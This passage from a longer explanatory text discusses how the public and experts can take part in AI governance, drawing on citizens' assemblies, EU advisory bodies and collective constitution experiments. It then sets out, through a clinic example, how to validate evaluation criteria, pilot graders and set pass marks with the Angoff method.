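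Ordinary people may also ask better questions. In spring 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, spent about 40 hours working out how their county should use AI. An expert who briefed them recalled that they asked whether an AI system could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate", according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Someone at the clinic should have asked the same question about the 96% figure. Mehr Demokratie campaigns for this kind of participation, so its account is probably flattering.

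Defenders of expert control reply that the public will demand the impossible, such as no missed emergencies, or will believe whoever briefs them. The first worry mostly goes away if people are told the drawbacks of each option before they choose, as in the example of the 2,000 needless hospital visits. The second is more serious, because whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence over a panel of beginners. Supporters of democratic control can point out that experts have blind spots too, and that ignorance is a reason to brief people rather than exclude them, although 40 hours of briefing won't make anyone a statistician.

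In the blog essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that assemblies of ordinary citizens are well suited to deciding how much risk a society is prepared to bear, and later to judging whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Xiyue also suggests that in an emergency, officials should act quickly within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.

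This seems right, and it works for the clinic too. Experts should test the criteria and work out the drawbacks of each possible pass mark. Patients should have the main say in choosing among the options, and should be able to send back a list that leaves out something they care about. They could also decide in advance how many missed warnings would justify switching the assistant off, so that patients don't keep getting bad advice while a meeting is arranged.

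### How the EU filled its Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, deals mainly with questions of fact, such as how to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission recruits them through a public call and must look for up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise in AI, its impacts or anything else relevant to enforcement, including applied sectors and fundamental rights. A doctor who studies medical chatbots could qualify, but being a patient would not be enough on its own.

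Members serve in a personal capacity. During their term, they can't be employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interests are public.

The rules on nationality are more contentious. The panel should include at least one and no more than three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. This applies only if the country has an applicant who meets the criteria and the panel can still cover the relevant fields. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

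Zenner blames the member states for the quotas, since the regulation needed their approval. Writing before the Commission had chosen anyone, he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert ready to work on advanced AI. He urged the Commission to use the provisos, though he would have preferred it to ignore the quotas and look for world-renowned researchers.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the limits of one and three. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), its comments on a draft of the regulation, it argued that the limits would give balanced representation and prevent any country from dominating, while leaving places for people from outside Europe. It shared Zenner's concern about technical depth and wanted the regulation to name fields such as model evaluation and cybersecurity, but the adopted text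 doesn't name them.

On the European Commission's list of members, 49 of the 60 are nationals of the 30 countries, one more than the quotas require. The other 11 come from places such as Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Egypt. Every EU country has at least one member, seven have three, and Liechtenstein has none. The Commission therefore found someone it considered qualified even in Malta and Cyprus, but the list doesn't show whether it had to turn down better people elsewhere.

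National quotas are an odd way to represent the public, since a Maltese computer scientist who serves in a personal capacity has no mandate from Maltese patients. The quotas make more sense as a source of local knowledge. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and an adviser who knows a country's language and institutions may notice when a test doesn't fit them. The proviso on expertise is the most important part of the rule because it lets the Commission put competence ahead of nationality when the two conflict.

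### One chair for business, one for everyone else

The EU represents interests in a separate body, the Advisory Forum. According to the European Commission, the forum has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applications. Five organisations, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards bodies, are permanent members.

The forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026 to lead it for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, from the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos, from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

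Two chairs make it harder for either side to control the agenda, but they don't balance the votes. Only 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a legal non-profit which itself has a member on the forum, considers this too few and asks whether the forum will become a lobbying channel for AI businesses. The figure is a crude measure of balance, because a university may not count as a non-profit while a trade association may. ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to select the members, so the forum had no say in guidelines that the Commission was preparing in the first half of 2026.

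### Four ways to bring in the people affected

A reserved seat gives a patient a permanent vote and time to learn the subject. But a single patient on a committee of nine can lose every vote eight to one, and after three years of meetings may think more like the rest of the committee than like other patients. Two or three patients who serve limited terms would be better.

A public consultation reaches more people, but mainly those with time and strong opinions, and the body that runs it can ignore their answers. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines government consultations on AI and concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. It uses a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them make the final decision, with a promise attached to each level. A clinic that asks patients for comments should at least tell them which promise it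 is making. Patients who expected to decide will be less willing to reply next time if the clinic only wanted feedback.

A panel drawn by lot avoids some of this, because nobody gets a seat by lobbying and the members have time to study the question. The Snohomish County Council also agreed beforehand to receive the residents' proposals officially and respond to them, but didn't promise to adopt them.

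Chance can still leave out small groups. Suppose 5% of the clinic's patients read English poorly. Each randomly drawn member has a 95% chance of coming from outside that group, so the chance that all 12 members of a panel do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

If a group makes up 5% of patients, a randomly selected panel of 12 patients has a 54% chance of including nobody from that group. The chance is 8% for a panel of 50 (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08) and falls below 5% only when the panel has at least 59 members. Even a panel of 50 has a 28% chance of including at most one patient from the group, and a lone member would have to speak for all the others.

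The calculation also assumes that everyone drawn agrees to come. In Snohomish County the organisers posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. A Swiss assembly chose its 40 members from survey respondents who had expressed interest, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Such assemblies probably include few people who find AI boring or frightening.

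Organisers can correct for this with quotas, for example by age and education, but only for characteristics they have thought of. They also usually set each quota separately, so a panel could have the right number of old people and the right number of people who read English poorly, but nobody in both groups.

The fourth method is to record dissent. Sixty Belgians drawn by lot discussed AI from February to April 2024. On the last day, all of them could comment on the final text, and their comments were either added to the text or included at the end of the report, according to Missions Publiques (2024). The EU regulation requires the Scientific Panel's opinions to be published, with exceptions for secrets, but doesn't mention dissenting opinions. It leaves the voting rules to the panel.

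Publishing dissent takes almost no effort and is useful later. If one member of the clinic's panel writes that the criteria ignore patients who use a translation app, and those patients then start to complain, the overseer knows which gap in the criteria to examine. Publishing dissent doesn't give the member any power during the vote, so it works better alongside reserved seats or a lottery than as a replacement for them.

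The clinic could sensibly give two or three patients full votes on the standing panel and convene a larger group, drawn by lot with quotas, whenever the pass mark comes up for review. Open consultation is most useful for finding problems that nobody on either panel has thought of.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot, in the best-documented early experiment in public input. Anthropic trains its models partly with a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. The principles therefore work much like evaluation criteria. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

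Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They could add their own statements after casting at least 30 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements.

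They didn't select the winners by simple majority. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If everyone in a group of 900 supports a statement but only 30% of a group of 100 do, the statement has 93% support overall but scores only 0.30. If 85% of each group supports it, it scores 0.72. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

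*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the project, reports that the public's list and the company's overlapped by roughly half. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, a difference that Anthropic describes as clear but small.

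Public input didn't ruin the model, but it's less clear that the public was in control. Anthropic published a long list of the judgement calls it made, including which statements to delete, how to merge similar ones and how to reword them for training. The organisers also had no direct measure of how well the model followed the public's principles.

Selecting participants for their familiarity with AI can exclude people the system affects. In a pilot, many people were confused and submitted off-topic statements, so the organisers admitted only those who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. Huang and colleagues cite a survey from March 2023 in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Many of the other 42% would be patients of clinics like the one in the example, where the assistant would answer their messages too.

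The scoring rule protects large minorities, but a group of 5% can disappear inside one of two big opinion groups. The rule also drops whatever people disagree about. It left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A list of principles can omit such statements, but an overseer setting a pass mark, by this rule or any other method, has to choose a number even if half the panel wants 90% and the other half 99%.

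*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes the process for offering no mathematical guarantees and for not building on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

### Later trials

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each review 5 to 20 prompts, rank four possible answers to each prompt and write their own criteria (*Collective alignment*, 2025). An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

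The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document, and a different model could produce a different interpretation. OpenAI then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, defer or reject, and didn't check the final wording with the participants. Its reason for keeping control has some merit. Participants judged one conversation at a time, while the company also had to consider whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. But even with sophisticated statistics, the exercise was a consultation, because OpenAI made the final decisions.

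In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether it matters who rates AI answers. From an existing set of human ratings, they used a lottery with quotas on seven characteristics, such as age, religion and education, to pick 145 raters who resembled the US adult population. They trained small models on different sets of ratings and compared them against 75 principles from the 2023 experiment. The model trained on the ratings from those 145 people came first under all six ranking methods, ahead of the model trained on everyone's ratings, even though it had less data.

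This is decent evidence that the choice of raters changes what a model learns. But "better" here means closer to principles from the 2023 sample, which excluded people unfamiliar with AI. The 145 people also never met, so we don't know what they would have concluded after a discussion.

Other researchers are trying to replace the meeting. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares three set-ups. In the first, a person joins a discussion with AI agents that represent the public, governments and companies. In the second, an agent interviews the person and then speaks for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI "policy writer" interviews everyone and decides alone. An overseer that used either of the last two would also have to evaluate the agents, because a patient can't easily tell whether an agent put her case properly.

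The most relevant project for the clinic is Samiksha, which Hamna, Bhat and colleagues created with civil-society organisations to evaluate health chatbots (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026). It brings communities' everyday needs and cultural practices into the evaluation, which goes further than asking people to comment on a list a company has already written.

### Who is missing from AI evaluation

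Such projects are still exceptions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and about Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. A model can therefore score well on a test of world knowledge while knowing little about most of the world.

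Of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined, only two controlled both the design of the evaluation and the computers, data, funding and model access needed to run it. These were a project by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on sentiment in texts. They were also the only two to reach a high degree of independence. Four others had African-led designs but depended at least partly on resources such as credits from technology companies, and were only partly independent.

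More computing power wouldn't always give institutions a larger role in evaluating AI. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Barcelona-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound. The evaluation ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the African institutions neither designed it nor did the analysis. Ten of their clinicians and researchers were credited as co-authors for collecting the images.

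The division of labour between government institutes may have affected the results of their 2025 joint test of AI agents, in which automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. Kenya's did, but the scoring used the lead institutes' tools, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the graders. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the division of labour caused the errors, since automated graders may simply be worse in languages with less training data.

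The gap doesn't follow national income exactly. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented role in running the models in any of the three joint tests. The African sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation to study, so we can't use it to estimate how common each arrangement is.

### Scoring each group separately

Even a well-chosen panel will miss a badly served minority if it sees only an average. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients find 94% of the answers acceptable, while the other 10%, who read English poorly, accept only 55%. If both groups send messages at the same rate, the average is

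0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 55% = 84.6% + 5.5% = 90.1%

The assistant passes if the pass mark is 90%. It gives 50,000 answers a week. The smaller group gets 5,000 of them, of which 2,250 are unacceptable, and the larger group gets 45,000, of which 2,700 are unacceptable. A tenth of the patients therefore receives about 45% of the unacceptable answers.

The average can also hide a decline. If the supplier raises acceptance in the larger group from 94% to 96%, acceptance in the smaller group can fall from 55% to 37% without changing the 90.1% average. Branford and Kraft cite experimental work on the same problem in benchmarks, where averaging over uneven coverage hides weaknesses in the less represented areas.

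The remedy is to score each group separately and require each to reach the pass mark. The larger group would pass with 94% and the smaller one would fail with 55%. Scoring this way requires enough cases from each group. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 100 for the smaller group, so that group's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. That's small enough to tell 55% from 90%, but not 86% from 90%. The sample would contain only about ten answers for a group that makes up 1% of patients, so the evaluator has to collect more for that group.

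No evaluator can score every group separately, so someone has to decide which groups get their own score. The clinic may not know who reads English poorly unless it asks. Statisticians can work out how many cases each score needs, but patients and the nurses who used to answer their questions are more likely to know who has been getting answers they can't use.

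## Approving evaluation criteria

Once the clinic has a panel, the supplier can send the panel a list of criteria to approve. The panel should settle seven things in order: the decision the evaluation serves, the property it measures, the test cases and metric, the results of a pilot, the pass mark, what to publish, and when the approval expires. The order matters most for the pass mark, because people who already know the assistant scores 91% will find it hard to set the mark at 92%.

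### Stating the decision and defining the property

The panel should ask for one sentence that states the decision the evaluation will inform and the consequence of each result. For example, if the assistant passes, it keeps answering messages about symptoms, and if it fails, nurses take those messages back within a week. "To monitor quality" is a bad answer because no score would change what anyone does.

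NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, follows the same order, in which an organisation's objectives determine its requirements and those requirements determine the tests. It also distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product meets the needs of its intended use. The supplier can verify without help that the assistant answers within a minute, but validation requires knowledge of the clinic, such as how far its patients live from a hospital.

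The sentence should also identify the system. Carro and colleagues recommend recording its version, settings and any tools it can use. Without these details, a pass for "the assistant" will seem to cover any model the supplier installs later.

The panel then needs a definition of the property clear enough for a stranger to apply. "Gives safe advice" is too vague, and so is "tells the patient when to seek urgent care" until someone decides which symptoms are urgent and whether "see a doctor soon" is enough. A usable definition would be: "If the message describes a symptom on the clinic's emergency list, the answer tells the patient where to go or whom to call, and how quickly." Where to go or whom to call should be scored separately from how quickly, since an assistant could be good at one and bad at the other.

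The supplier should also list what the definition leaves out, such as how long the patient waited for the answer. NIST gives a similar example, in which an organisation defines the security of an AI system as the security of its model, so the result doesn't cover the surrounding infrastructure.

Some properties can't be defined this way. NIST thinks that testing may never fully settle heavily debated questions, such as some about ethical behaviour. If the supplier proposes "treats patients with dignity" and can't define it, the panel should remove it from the list and say publicly that nobody has tested it. Approving a poor substitute, such as counting how often the assistant writes "please", would be worse than having no criterion.

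### Testing validity

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users say it captures. Psychologists developed formal ways to assess it because they wanted to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to tests of language models. The table lists six of the kinds of validity the paper distinguishes, each with a check the clinic's panel could make.

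| Kind of validity | What it asks | A check for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look right to someone who knows the subject? | A nurse reads the criterion and twenty cases |
| Content | Do the cases cover every important part of the property? | A doctor compares the cases with the emergency list |
| Ecological | Do the cases resemble real use? | Staff compare them with last month's messages, typing errors included |
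| Predictive | Does the score forecast what happens later? | The clinic follows up patients with urgent symptoms |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same property? | Doctors judge the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts |
| Discriminant | Does the score stay the same when only something else changes? | The evaluator adds or removes polite phrases and grades again |

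The clinic's original test fails the discriminant check badly, because 890 of its 960 passes depended on the stock closing line. If the supplier deleted that line, the score could fall from 96% to 7%, even though patients with urgent symptoms would be no worse off, assuming the 70 good answers to them didn't depend on the line.

The convergent check is probably the most useful thing the panel can do in an afternoon. Two doctors read the answers to the 100 urgent messages and mark the ones they would refuse to send. The panel should compare the doctors' verdicts with the grader's on each answer, as well as the totals. If the doctors reject 30 answers and the grader rejects a different 30, both will report a 70% pass rate, but the grader is measuring something different from the doctors.

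Predictive validity is the hardest to establish, because serious harm is rare and the clinic may never hear about a patient who went to a hospital elsewhere. The panel will usually have to approve criteria without this evidence, and should say so. A supplier that replies that its doctors looked at the criteria and found them sensible has shown only face validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 existing benchmarks, so there is already a method to work from.

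### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

A supplier may try to skip these checks by proposing a well-known benchmark. The review by Bean and colleagues is a good reason to refuse. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". This left 2,189 papers. An AI model then screened out those that clearly didn't fit, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

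About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their test questions from easily available data. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

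Bean and colleagues explain how convenient data can mislead. In a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so an AI model's score wouldn't show whether it could handle awkward numbers. They also judged GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. It was introduced as a probe of reasoning more broadly, which needs more justification. Models also did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones had leaked into their training data.

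The percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It is fairly easy to settle whether a paper contains a statistical test, but reviewers can disagree about whether a definition is "contested". The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing them at these conferences, and a supplier may well propose one of those. The reviewers came mostly from universities, led by Oxford, and one author has a grant from Meta for research on evaluating language models, but it's hard to see how any of them would benefit from such an unflattering result.

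The review shows that acceptance at a leading conference is weak evidence that a benchmark is good, although the clinic can't use the review to determine whether a particular benchmark is bad. The panel should ask for the same evidence of validity whether the supplier wrote the test itself or took it from a well-known paper.

### Choosing the test cases and metric

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a group of independent experts write and update the European Union's standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. The group would sit within the EU's Scientific Panel or its Advisory Forum. The authors work at RAND, an American research organisation, and the European think tank Interface. They give a useful list of requirements for this step, made up of four qualities, or "desiderata", that they want evaluations to have.

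Internal validity means that the result is true in the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a question substantially changed the results, and another test of AI models that gave noisy results over ten runs with the same wording. The clinic's panel should therefore ask how many cases there are, how often the evaluator ran each one, and whether rewording them changed the results. A single run is inadequate, particularly if the supplier can't say whether it was the first.

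External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content, but didn't account for users cheaply removing the safeguards with some further training. The result was a poor guide to the risk in the real world. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it tested only neatly written messages in fluent English. Most of the test cases should be a random sample of real messages, with extra cases for rare emergencies and small groups of patients.

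Reproducibility means that someone else can get a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions. The panel should ask the supplier to keep all three, along with the assistant's answers. If the supplier says nobody can repeat the test because the grader has been updated, the panel has to take the result on trust.

Portability means that different organisations can run the evaluation on their own equipment without rebuilding it. Paskov and colleagues mention Inspect, software from the British government's AI institute, as a starting point. For a single clinic, portability is the least urgent of the four. It would matter more to a health authority comparing ten suppliers, or to a clinic that wanted to replace its evaluator.

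The four qualities are of little help in judging whether the property is worth measuring. For example, the clinic could count the words "emergency department" in a perfectly reproducible and portable way. The panel should ask for a metric that gives the share of urgent messages whose answers meet the criterion, reported separately for each group of patients it has chosen to protect, because an average over all messages would encourage the stock closing line again.

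### Having experts write the criteria

A panel that meets once a month can't write detailed criteria for thousands of different messages. Two projects have recruited larger groups of experts to write such criteria.

A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for grading the answers. Hisada and colleagues later adapted it for Japan. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are mainly useful as a warning that average scores can hide such weaknesses.

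OpenAI created HealthBench and sells models that compete on it, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards. The physicians make the criteria more credible, but the company still designed the exercise. It dealt with disagreement partly by releasing a separate version limited to 34 criteria that physicians had validated by consensus. Grading on these criteria is safer, but the criteria doctors disagree on may be the ones that most need the panel's attention. Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in the original criteria, which shows that expert authorship doesn't guarantee good wording.

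The second project, described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), addresses disagreement more explicitly. Forum AI, an organisation that builds AI graders, turns experts' reasoning into written standards. Its staff interview senior practitioners about real AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small internal group then drafts the standards. Other experts, such as scholars and journalists with long experience of the subject, apply them to a set of answers. Engineers adjust an AI grader until it reproduces the experts' verdicts. The standards stay fixed during this adjustment, so nobody can rewrite a criterion to suit the grader.

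When two experts disagree about an answer, a more senior one decides. If the same disagreement keeps recurring, the team assumes the criterion is probably badly worded and revises it. When reasonable experts disagree even though the wording is clear, the team asks a larger group, and takes a majority vote if that group can't agree either.

The project has so far tested this only on AI answers about the news. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards graded the same material independently. Goldfarb and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and set 0.67 as the minimum. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

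| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI grader's match with the final expert verdict (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a biased answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the grader finds most of the cases the experts flagged and rarely flags others. The two columns use different scales, so the table doesn't show that the AI grader agrees with the experts better than the experts agree with each other. The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the minimum.

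Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own methods of grading sources without seeing any expert verdicts. The expert-guided grader's agreement with the experts on which sources were problematic was 0.79, where 0 is chance, while the agents' methods scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because their own categories defined what counted as a problem and the agents had only one round of revision. The gap is still large, and it gives reason to doubt a supplier that let an AI model write the criteria alone.

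The expert-guided grader did much worse on whole answers. Its scores for how well an answer was sourced overall correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'. That would worry the clinic, because patients receive whole answers.

All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, although two also have university posts. Forum AI argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that AI companies can't impartially evaluate their own systems, and it offers panels like its own as the remedy. Forum AI therefore benefits from the finding that expert guidance is indispensable. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have given different verdicts, and that they would need new experts and standards for health care.

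The clinic can copy the sequence of interviews, draft, independent grading and revision, but it should be more careful with the majority vote. If five of nine doctors accept "seek help if it gets worse" as clear advice, the AI grader will learn to accept it, and the four objections will disappear. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to preserve such ambiguity in future. The panel should ask for the vote on every disputed criterion, and decide for itself those that depend on how much risk patients should bear.

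### Piloting the criteria

Before approving criteria, the panel should have at least three people who didn't write them grade the same 50 or so answers separately. It should then check how well the graders agreed on each criterion and read the answers they disagreed on.

A supplier may report that its graders agreed 90% of the time, which sounds good but can mean nothing. Suppose two graders each approve 95% of answers at random, without reading them. They will both approve an answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both reject it with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so they agree on

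0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the answers. The panel should therefore insist on a measure that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

The same clinicians can agree well on one criterion and hardly at all on another. In *CDTD-Agent*, thirty senior clinicians scored recommendations for one diabetes case on eight criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between single ratings ranged from 0.045 on the worst criterion to 0.771 on the best, which was whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate. An average over all eight criteria would hide the ones that need rewriting.

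Averaging several people's ratings helps less than one might hope. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, the reliability of a single clinician's rating was 0.109, and that of the average of five clinicians was 0.379. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings, when a single rating has reliability r, is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

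With r = 0.109, it would take about 33 clinicians to reach 0.8. Rewriting the criterion is cheaper.

Agreement between graders can be low even when the criteria are well worded. If all the answers are about equally good, the scores differ mainly because of the graders' tastes. This may partly explain the low agreement in the connective-tissue study, where the clinicians rated medical correctness favourably throughout. The pilot should therefore include some plainly dangerous answers.

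Discussing the criteria before the full test helps graders. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six family physicians in Kenya discussed unclear ratings until they interpreted the eleven criteria in the same way. Such discussions can leave graders with a shared understanding that isn't written down. The panel can check for this by seeing whether someone who missed the discussion interprets the final wording the same way. Checking the AI grader against the human graders is a separate job for the auditor.

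Panel members should see where the graders disagreed, but not the assistant's total score, until they have set the pass mark.

### Setting the pass mark with the Angoff method

The Angoff method is a widely used way to set an exam's pass mark. It is named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, goes through the exam question by question, and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each one right. The average of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average across all the judges is the pass mark for the exam.

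At the clinic, each panel member would imagine an assistant that is only just safe enough to keep. For a message about crushing chest pain, a member might expect it to give the right advice 99% of the time. For a message about tiredness that could be an early sign of heart trouble, the same member might accept 75%. Suppose five members do this for every urgent test case and reach the averages below. About 5,000 urgent messages arrive each week, so each average implies a number of missed warnings.

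| Member | Pass mark | Missed warnings a week at that mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 600 |
| B | 90% | 500 |
| C | 91% | 450 |
| D | 93% | 350 |
| E | 98% | 100 |
| Average | 92% | 400 |

The five marks differ from the average by −4, −2, −1, 1 and 6 points. Their standard deviation, which measures the spread, is

√((16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 36) / 4) ≈ 3.8 points

The standard error of the average is 3.8 / √5 ≈ 1.7 points. If the clinic recruited another five members from the same kinds of people, their average would typically differ from the true average of such people by a point or two. The panel's 92% is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate of safety.

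It also depends heavily on member E. Without E, the average falls to 90.5%, which would allow 75 more missed warnings a week. The panel can have a good reason to exclude a mark, for example if the member misunderstood the task, but strictness isn't a good reason. If E is the patient who lives two hours from the hospital, dropping her mark would remove the view she was appointed to represent. Before anyone submits a mark, the panel should decide whether it will use the average or the median (91% here) and when it may exclude a member's mark.

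Exam boards often let judges discuss and revise their estimates. The clinic's panel should do the same while reviewing the missed warnings and an estimate of the unnecessary hospital visits that each pass mark would cause. A member who sees that a pass mark of 88% would allow 600 missed warnings a week may well reconsider.

The Angoff method may require members to guess more for AI than for exams, because teachers have met many students who barely passed, but hardly anyone has experience of a barely acceptable medical assistant. If the clinic has records of how often its nurses gave the right advice by phone, these would be a useful reference point. Even so, the method is much better than the usual alternatives, which are to copy a round number from another contract or to set the pass mark slightly below the assistant's current score.

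The panel also has to decide what to do about close results. Suppose the assistant gives acceptable answers to 186 of 200 urgent test messages, or 93%. The standard error of that score is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 1.8 points

The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, therefore runs from roughly 89.5% to 96.5%. The assistant hasn't clearly passed, because it scored only one point above the pass mark. That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in its score, and the pass mark is uncertain too.

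If the system's true rate of acceptable answers is 93%, it would take about 2,600 cases for its one-point lead over the 92% mark to equal two standard errors. A simpler rule is to require a score at least two standard errors above the mark, which means 191 acceptable answers out of 200. This rule requires the supplier to show that the system meets the mark, which seems right when a mistake could kill someone. For a criterion such as politeness, the panel could accept 93%.

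### Publishing reasons and dissents

The panel should publish the criteria, the pass mark, each member's mark and the reasons for any dissent. If it reports only that it "approved the criteria after careful consideration", outsiders have nothing to disagree with. NIST also recommends that evaluators document what they couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they put one objective ahead of another. The clinic could report, for example, that nobody knows whether a higher score prevents deaths, and that member E considered 400 missed warnings a week indefensible.

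The test cases should stay secret. Forum AI publishes its standards and how it checks them but keeps its test questions private, because companies could otherwise prepare their models for those questions instead of improving the models generally. It also aims to keep about 65% of the questions between rounds so that results remain comparable, and replaces the rest as the subject changes. That's a sensible compromise for the clinic, provided the overseer can inspect every question.

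### Review dates and the risk of freezing the science

The last item is an expiry date, which also addresses the main objection to approving criteria at all. AI evaluation is a young science, so a criterion that looks good now may look foolish within a year. Once a criterion is in a contract or a law, suppliers will design for it and evaluators will have little reason to try anything better. Paskov and colleagues favour standards, but they warn that rigid ones could slow the field down, that extra procedures could put off new evaluators, and that a standard could make people feel safer than they are.

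NIST has responded to the same problem by proposing only shared terms and a broad framework in its July 2025 outline. The outline leaves out detailed technical requirements because the field is changing too fast.

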